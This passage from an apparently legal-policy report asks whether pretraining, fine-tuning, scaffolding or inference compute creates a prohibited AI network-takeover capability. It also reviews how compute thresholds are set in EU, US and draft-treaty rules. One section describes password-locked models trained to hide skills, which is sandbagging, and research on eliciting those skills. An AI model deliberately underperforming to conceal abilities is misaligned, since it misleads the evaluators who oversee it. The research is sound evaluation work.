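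Those networks were weakly defended. A harder range called Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with no human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. A test that stopped the model after 15 hours would have missed about half of the successes. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Constantin also reports a misconfiguration, so the result does not show what the public can do with the model. The capability shown is still close to the one that the law in the example prohibits.

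Firm A published its weights, so the results for open-weight models are more relevant to the example, and they are weaker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. Firm C's 100 billion tokens would be enough for 1,000 such runs, costing about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 or $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many small firms could afford either sum, but on this evidence, spending it would not get the model past the point where it stalled.

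### Where extra compute stops helping

Outside cybersecurity, the benefit of a larger inference budget varies widely. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
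| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because of where the comparison starts. AISI reports that performance on the same two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Evaluators already allow enough tokens to capture most of that gain.

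HealthBench is a clearer case of a plateau, since every model stopped improving within the typical budget. The software usually ended a run because the model had begun to repeat essentially the same answer, rather than because it had run out of tokens. More than 90% of the unsuccessful runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended the same way. By contrast, all ten models that AISI tested on short hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

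A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it lacked the skill to go further, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already near the maximum score. An expert who tells a court that more compute "made no difference" should say which reason applies.

### How much training can inference replace?

The previous section expressed the benefit of fine-tuning as an equivalent amount of training compute. Researchers have made similar estimates for inference. They usually count in orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten and two orders are a factor of a hundred. Reviewing earlier work, including a 2023 study from the research group Epoch AI, Ord reports that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Ord suggests a rule of thumb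 within that range:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

In the example, Firm A used 9×10^23 FLOP for training. Suppose people normally let this model use 1 million tokens on a hacking task, and Firm C allows 100 million. Those two extra orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, or a factor of about 25. The model would perform like one trained with 2.3×10^25 FLOP. The run would take 2 × 30 billion × 100 million = 6×10^18 FLOP, which is less than 0.001% of A's training compute.

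The answer depends heavily on the exchange rate:

| Extra inference per task | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.7 | Rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8×10^24 | 4.5×10^24 | 9×10^24 |
| 100 times | 9×10^24 | 2.3×10^25 | 9×10^25 |

All six figures exceed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but A's training run did not. This is why Ord sees inference as a threat to training-compute thresholds.

Later data give some support to the middle column. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published scores on a set of graduate-level science questions and concluded that saving one order of magnitude of training takes about 1.4 orders more inference. That is about 0.7 orders of training saved per order of inference, almost exactly Ord's figure. However, the token counts behind that conclusion, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14, or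 about 1.16 orders, which implies a rate closer to 0.86. The comparison also counts tokens rather than FLOP, and a token usually takes less computation on a model with less training, because such models tend to be smaller. Both corrections make inference look like a better substitute for training than the post's estimate does.

The rate of 1 is less well supported, because Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses a one-for-one trade as a simple example, not a measured result.

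Epoch AI expects extra inference compute to substitute for training compute only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. In the data that Ruiloba Portilla collected, scores levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any given inference budget. The gains from extra inference can also vary by task. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as its smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

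A court should therefore not treat 2.3×10^25 as a measurement of Firm C's system. The figure is an average across tasks and models, and the hacking results suggest that an individual model may stop improving long before a hundredfold increase. The calculation is better evidence that a small amount of computing can matter than of how much it mattered in a particular case.

Falling prices let more people afford large amounts of inference-time compute. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that drop comes from better models, so the cost of running the same weights falls more slowly. But a capability that only a large company can afford to run today may be within a small firm's budget in a year or two.

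### What Firm C leaves behind

Fine-tuning produces new weights, or at least an adapter, which investigators can seize and test, but scaffolding and inference produce no new model file. Firm C's copy of the weights is identical to the one B published, so an examiner who looked only at that file would find no trace of what C had done. The evidence would be in the scaffold's code, the usage logs and the computing bills. The decisive change could be a single number in a settings file, such as a token limit raised from 2.5 million to 50 million.

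The capability also exists only while the weights and software run together. If C shuts the system down, it still has both, and neither can take over a network alone, but C can restart the system at any time. A law against possessing a capable system has to specify whether having the idle parts counts as possession. It also has to address a system that succeeds only after 15 hours of unattended work, when nobody at the firm may yet know what it can do.

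Different people may supply those parts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that an agent's capability can lie in the scaffolding as much as in the model, and distinguishes the developer, the deployer, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes the model or builds the scaffold. Even Firm C's role could be split. One firm might give away a scaffold, another might rent out access to the model, and a customer might write the instructions and pay for the tokens, and none of them might know much about the others. Some parts may not come from a person at all. Constantin reports that the models built or repaired some of their own tools during the Zero Energy tests.

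## Whether the later step created the capability or revealed it

Firm A's best defence is that its model lacked the prohibited capability when training ended. Firms B and C would like to prove that the capability was already in A's weights and their own work only brought it out. Under a law against developing a system with the capability, this dispute may decide who committed the offence. A created the capability if it was already in the weights; otherwise, B created it by further training or C created it by assembling the system. The answer matters much less for an offence of possessing or running such a system, because that offence applies to whoever has the working system.

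Since 2025, AI researchers have been having a similar argument about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Their experiments are useful to a court, though most concern mathematics and puzzles rather than hacking.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it may fail a task 99 times and succeed on the hundredth. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass@k at a large k is a rough measure of what the model can do when someone has the patience to keep trying and can recognise a success. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then:

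pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p is 2% and an attacker makes 200 attempts. The chance that all fail is 0.98^200, or 1.8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%.

Testers do not know p. They run n attempts, count the c successes, and use a standard estimator:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of k-attempt groups that contain only failures. For example, with 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 8,568 ÷ 15,504, or about 45%.

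An average score of 2% across many tasks does not always rise with repeated attempts. A model that always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest also averages 2%, and it will still solve only one in fifty after 200 attempts at each task. An expert therefore needs the results for each task.

A score of zero is also ambiguous. If a model fails 200 times out of 200, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that no finite number of attempts can distinguish an impossible result from a very unlikely one. Yet given enough attempts, even random typing would produce any answer.

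Whether A's model "had" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts the law allows. A high limit is more realistic for an attacker working at home on a stolen file than for one facing alert defenders.

### Evidence that training reveals existing ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once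 in 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the result in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. They read the original model's answers to 25 very hard problems that it had occasionally solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is also an unlikely explanation because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

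A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It isolated 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the weights alone and changed only how the software draws answers from the model. Their program favours whole answers to which the model gives a high probability. It raises each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Because the program can't calculate this exactly for every possible answer, it repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version.

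On a test of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test it did slightly better than reinforcement learning. The method needs no training and no answer checker, but it generates about nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. Firm C could use either version on A's weights without help from B.

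However, the method works less well on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest. The model solved 10.0% of problems with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with Karan and Du's method and 23.1% after reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues then let the original model write each answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement on four years of AIME problems. In court, B could say that A's model wrote 96% of each answer, and A could reply that its model did not make the choices that mattered. B would also point out that the original model caught up after 256 attempts, solving 61.6% of the problems to the trained model's 61.4%.

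### Evidence that training can create ability

It is hard to create a new ability with reinforcement learning, because a model that fails every attempt at a problem gets no signal from it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got round this by giving partial credit. They used puzzles written in a programming language they had invented, which could not have been in any model's pretraining data. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. The researchers first rewarded it for each test case its program passed, and then only for complete solutions. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly and eventually reached 100%.

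Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier project in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities on letter puzzles it had done poorly at. They conclude that the outcome depends on the set-up, and that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the training methods are weaker.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining as well. They trained a small model from scratch on the basic moves of an artificial puzzle, so they knew exactly what its pretraining data contained. The model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test puzzles. After reinforcement learning, it could solve puzzles of that difficulty within 16 attempts. The researchers classified every move in the solutions and found that the model had learned valid shortcuts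 that were absent from pretraining, each combining several basic moves. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained an existing language model to simplify logic circuits.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller gain on mazes. A model that read images never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

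These experiments disprove the claim that reinforcement learning only ever reveals capabilities the model already has. They do not show how often it creates new ones in practice, because the researchers chose or designed puzzles that the original model could not solve.

The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), early training strengthens the successful approaches that the model already uses most, and may make rarer ones less likely. Once those common approaches are close to their maximum probability, training is more likely to strengthen a rare but better one when the model happens to try it.

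A falling pass@256 can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that it once could, so the total fell. An expert who compares only the totals could miss a new ability that the law prohibits.

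B's training may also import an ability from another model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model to write solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while reinforcement learning without the stronger model's solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised success at every number of attempts. If B distilled a stronger model, B will find it harder to argue that its training only revealed a capability A had created.

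### Agents that use tools

Studies of multi-step tasks are closer to the example, because Firm C runs an agent, but their findings conflict. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of published models, each an original and the developer's own further-trained version. It gave the originals a simple scaffold and allowed every model up to 128 attempts at each task. In a simulated online shop, the original Gemma-4-31B failed every attempt at 12% of the tasks, compared with 44% for the further-trained version, although the further-trained version was more reliable on the tasks it could do.

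Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained models on multi-step tasks and found that the trained versions outperformed the originals at every number of attempts tested. The trained models had become better at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error into a programming task, the trained model finished 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original. The advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the software allowed only a few turns.

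The two teams used different models, tasks and software. Oh and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning in the further-trained models, which may have made the original models look better by comparison. On this evidence, an expert cannot tell a court what reinforcement learning generally does to an agent and has to test the models in the case.

### What the base model could already do

Qu argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model. Qu separates the ability to produce a complete solution from the ability to carry out its individual parts, which gives three main situations. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the example.

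| What A's model can do | What later training has to do | Effect on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes solves the whole task | Make success more frequent | Supports the claim that A made the capability |
| Does each part, but almost never the whole | Join the parts together | Both sides have a serious argument |
| Cannot do some of the parts | Teach the missing skills | Supports the claim that B made it |

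Taking over a network involves many steps, most of them ordinary system administration, so the middle row may well be the usual case. Joining the parts takes ability beyond performing each one. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could perform every part reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest number of worked examples of the whole task fixed this.

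The base model's earlier training also matters, because the same work by B could create an ability in one firm's model and reveal it in another's. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that improved during reinforcement learning by choosing between strategies that earlier fine-tuning had supplied. A model shown only one strategy did not find the other. If A supplied both strategies before release, B's training did little more than select one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only sharpened existing skills when supervised fine-tuning came first.

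### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In most of these studies, nobody knows for certain what the original model could do. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Someone without the password would conclude that the model lacked the skill.

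Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the skill completely. It could also recover skills that the demonstrations did not cover, including some behind different passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may fail when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the hidden skill exceeds what people can do.

Later work has added other ways to recover hidden skills. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that grafting, a technique that intervenes inside the model, matched fine-tuning on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On locked models published by another team, grafting recovered 94% to 99% of the hidden performance in two cases but only 44% in a third. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural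 interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

These experiments suggest a test for the court. An expert could fine-tune A's model and a comparable model known to lack the skill on the same handful of demonstrations. If only A's model becomes competent, the demonstrations probably uncovered the skill rather than taught it. If A's model does not become competent, that is weaker evidence that it lacked the skill, because even deliberately hidden abilities sometimes come back only in part.

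### Running the parts separately and together

To find out what B and C contributed, an expert should test A's model alone, with each change separately, and with both changes together. The invented scores below are the percentage of trials in which a system takes over a test network. In this illustration, the law prohibits any system that scores 50 or more.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| A's base model | 2 |
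| B's fine-tuned model, without C's scaffold | 20 |
| A's base model in C's scaffold | 15 |
| B's fine-tuned model in C's scaffold | 70 |

Only the last system is illegal. If the effects of the two changes just added up, it would score 2 + 18 + 13 = 33, which is below the threshold. The other 37 points appear only when fine-tuning and scaffolding are combined.

How much each change seems to contribute depends on which one the expert adds first:

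| Order | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning first | 20 − 2 = 18 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Scaffolding first | 70 − 15 = 55 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Average | 36.5 | 31.5 |

The averages add up to 68, the full rise from 2 to 70. Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. By this measure, B supplied about 54% of the improvement and C about 46%.

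A criminal court does not use those percentages to decide guilt. It finds each defendant guilty or not guilty, depending on whether they committed the forbidden act with the required state of mind. Two people can both be fully guilty of one crime, and a person who contributed most of a result may be innocent because they had no reason to expect it. A criminal court may consider a defendant's role at sentencing, after conviction, and a civil court can divide damages between defendants.

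The shares also depend on how the expert counts the changes. If the expert counted C's larger token budget as a third change, the test would need eight runs and an average over six orders, and the shares could shift even though nobody's conduct had changed. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that their own percentages do not represent separate causes that add up to the total.

The four scores are more useful than the shares. The system scores 15 without B's fine-tuning and 20 without C's scaffold, so both changes were necessary to cross the line, as was A's pretraining. All three firms therefore meet the "but for" test of causation, and the court has to distinguish between them by other means, such as intervening acts and what each firm knew.

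The test is only fair if every system gets a comparable chance. A scaffold designed for B's model may suit A's badly. Oh and colleagues found that their simple scaffold raised the average pass@32 of eight original models on a tool-use test from 15% to 49%, but made further-trained models worse. An expert should therefore also try A's model in a scaffold adapted to it. Every system needs a generous number of turns, given Zhu and colleagues' results, and the same number of attempts as the others. A's score of 2 is for single attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, allowing 200 attempts would raise the score of A's model alone to 98, far over the line.

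### Showing which model came from which

The prosecution must first prove that B's model descends from A's, which is usually straightforward with access to both sets of weights. Trainers start each new model from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. In a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the correlation between unrelated models would typically be about 0.0002 by chance, while the correlation between a lightly fine-tuned copy and its original would be close to 1.

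A modifier can disguise a copy by rearranging the model's internal units and their connections, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's behaviour. The examiner then has to match the units before comparing the two models. Some modifiers also average the weights of several models, so the result has more than one source model.

Similar weights show that two models are related but not which came first, and both may descend from an older model. Publication dates, download records and file hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents) can help establish the order. An adapter leaves a more specific trace. If B's weights include a merged adapter of rank 16, subtracting A's weight matrix from B's leaves a matrix of about that rank.

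The evidence is weaker when the examiner can only send questions to a model, because a student model can pick up its teacher's recognisable habits through distillation without sharing any of the teacher's weights. Zhang and colleagues' trained model, for example, began its AIME answers with "Alright" so consistently that 16 responses to a problem contained only about three different openings, compared with almost 16 for the original.

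Proof of descent does not show when the capability appeared. To show that, the expert must run the combination test with the parts as they were, and some may no longer exist. C may have deleted its logs or overwritten its settings, a tool may have changed, and the model's host may have withdrawn the old version. The expert can rebuild a similar system, but C can reply that its system used fewer tokens or a different prompt. Unless a statute requires firms to keep records, these gaps usually help the defendant, because the prosecution has to prove what the system was.

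### Reasonable doubt

Some of the uncertainty is statistical, and more trials will reduce it. A score of 70 from 100 independent trials has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61 to 79, which is entirely above a line of 50. For a score of 55, the interval is about 45 to 65, which includes 50, so the true score could be on either side of the line. Repeating a whole test can also give a different result. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the same original model scored from about 8.2% to 10.3% on the same 120 problems.

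Running more trials does not stop the result from depending on the tester's skill. A success proves that the system could do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right prompt, tool or budget. To convict A of making the capability, prosecutors must show that it was present in A's model. Convicting B of creating it requires proof that it was absent from that model, which is harder to establish because B's expert can raise a doubt with just one credible method of getting A's unmodified weights to do the task.

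If the expert used fine-tuning to draw out the ability, A can reply that the expert's training created it. A can make the same objection if the expert used a long or specialised scaffold. The expert's evidence is stronger when the intervention is small and does not improve a comparison model.

If the evidence proves that either A or B created the capability but leaves a reasonable doubt about which, the court must acquit both firms, provided they acted independently and the offence covers only the creator. A legislature could reduce the scope for dispute by fixing the number of attempts, the token budget and the tools permitted when testing a model. The court would then ask whether A's model crossed the capability threshold under those conditions, and would not have to decide what was latent in its weights.

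## What training-compute definitions count and what they miss

A training-compute threshold avoids the dispute about hidden abilities, because the court only has to determine how much computation went into training a model. Drafters still have to decide which operations count, whether to add together the computation done by different firms, and when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it. Existing rules differ on all three points, and legislators wrote most of those rules to impose reporting and safety duties, not prison sentences.

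### The EU's two lines and the one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the firm that develops the model and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). That presumption brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks such as loss of control.

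The count is cumulative and, under Recital 111 of the Act, includes all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It can therefore include a teacher model's inference when a provider uses that model to write training examples. It excludes inference for customers after deployment. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines offers two ways to estimate the total, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The architecture-based method resembles the training formula given earlier.

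For modifiers, the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It expects such a change when:

modifier's training FLOP > ⅓ × original model's training FLOP

The modifier then becomes the provider of a new model, though its duties cover only the modification. For Firm A's model the threshold is 3×10^23 FLOP, and Firm B used about 1.2% of that.

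Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion, not the only possible trigger. On that reading, a small modification that added a dangerous capability might still make B a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this reading, because it ties provider status specifically to the one-third threshold and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

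A modifier who runs a full modern programme of reinforcement learning could use enough compute to cross the threshold, but adding one narrow skill takes far less. In the small-model experiments described earlier, the optimal share of total compute for reinforcement learning reached about 28%, equal to 39% of the pretraining compute.

Because the threshold is a third of the original compute, it rises with the strength of the base model. Someone who modifies a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may use 3.3×10^23 before becoming a provider, but for a model trained with 10^26 the allowance is a hundred times larger. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can have the most effect on a strong base model. According to the law firm Freshfields, modifiers who do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it should apply a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of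 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier of the 10^26 model who knows the original figure therefore has ten times the allowance of one who has to use the fallback.

The guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications are counted together, or who must keep a model compliant after a modification below the compute threshold. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider what it has changed, so Orrick suggests that providers require this by contract. Such terms are difficult to combine with a genuinely open licence, and a firm like A, which lets anyone download its weights, has little means of enforcing them.

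Original providers face no equivalent test. Any further training they do, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A fine-tuning run that would only update the model if the original provider did it can therefore create a new model, with a new provider, if an outsider does it.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of the risks that a change might introduce or amplify. That would give a regulator a way to reach B. However, their scale of customisation measures how deeply someone has altered the model. It puts prompting and connecting a model to documents at the low end and fine-tuning near the top, so Firm C would count as having hardly altered the model.

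### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, sets a training-compute threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, the total includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Including integer operations matters because some chips can run parts of a model in whole-number arithmetic, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss.

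The law defines the model and the person separately. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose A had trained a model with 1.2×10^26 operations and B had then fine-tuned it. B's version could be a frontier model, because the count includes A's original run. But B has used only a tiny fraction of the required computing power, so on the more natural reading B is not a frontier developer and would have no duties for that model.

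The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that legislators narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups it with SB 53 and an Illinois bill as a model for a federal draft that has largely the same definition of a frontier model. SB 53 and RAISE both place duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. DeepSeek's distillation into Qwen2.5-32B, which needed about $10,000 of chip time to prepare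 the examples, would have fallen far below that threshold.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had the most developed rule on modification. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million would have become responsible for the result as a new covered model. Otherwise, the fine-tuned copy was a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to take precautions against the harm it might cause. The bill expressly applied the same rule to copies combined with other software, so the original developer would also have been responsible for the risk from scaffolding.

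The policy writer Dean Ball has drafted a statute with a much simpler rule, under which anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially changes its weights is the developer of the resulting model, however little compute they use. B would therefore count as a developer, but so would every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to adjust its writing style.

### The federal bills of late 2026

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, three bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, and all would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The bills would regulate frontier models rather than punish people for training them.

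The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, follows California's approach. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". As in California, the wording doesn't settle whether someone who modifies a model must count the compute used by its original trainer.

The July text also uses "substantial modification" in an unusual way, to mean a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, adding a feature or releasing its weights. A developer would therefore have to reassess its model when it releases the weights and loses control of later changes, which is a sensible time to consider what modifiers might do. But the duty covers only models already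 over the threshold, and it falls on the firm releasing the model, not on the firm that later changes it.

Under this bill, the compute threshold would determine which developers the regulator supervises, but crossing it would not be a crime. A developer could face up to 10 years in prison for willfully breaching an emergency order addressed to it, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Representative Lori Trahan has since published a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the least prescriptive of the three bills.

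The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, relies more on testing. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow or restrict the inputs to development, presumably including compute. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but gives no compute figure. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence before release. That would control what A may publish, but it would not apply to C, because C never releases anything.

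An older Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, relies on compute alone. It covers any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the bill as introduced, a person who deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

### The draft treaty

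The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the reasoning and a full draft. A version of the treaty also appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* gives these limits:

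| Compute in one run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report before starting; inspectors may monitor |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

A report must include the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors get supervised access to the data. If the inspectors do not respond within 30 days, the trainer may go ahead, although the inspectors can extend the deadline. During training, they can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if they see worrying capabilities. The treaty therefore combines compute thresholds with a check on capability, at least while training is under way. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* describes a stricter arrangement in which American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run.

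If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under its definitions, inspectors count either the total operations in the number format the trainer used or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a trainer can't reduce the count by switching to less precise numbers.

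The treaty defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, and any training of a model that existed before the treaty. This prevents a firm from giving a powerful existing model another 9×10^23 FLOP of "pretraining". Unlike the EU's threshold, the treaty's limit on post-training does not rise with the compute used to train the base model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the treaty bans post-training at less than 1/300 of the compute at which the EU treats a modifier as a provider.

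Even so, small fine-tuning runs fall well below the post-training limit. Under the treaty, a firm could repeat one pass of Xiaomi's distillation, at about 4.2×10^21 FLOP, without even having to report it. DeepSeek's R1 project might have exceeded the limit. At the chip speed assumed earlier, its 147,000 chip-hours come to about 2×10^23 FLOP, twice the limit, but the real count may have been lower because chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than in ordinary training.

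The treaty sets no limit on inference. Running a finished model doesn't optimise its parameters, so C conducts no training run. The restrictions on research don't obviously cover what C does either, because the definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, and gives prompting as the example.

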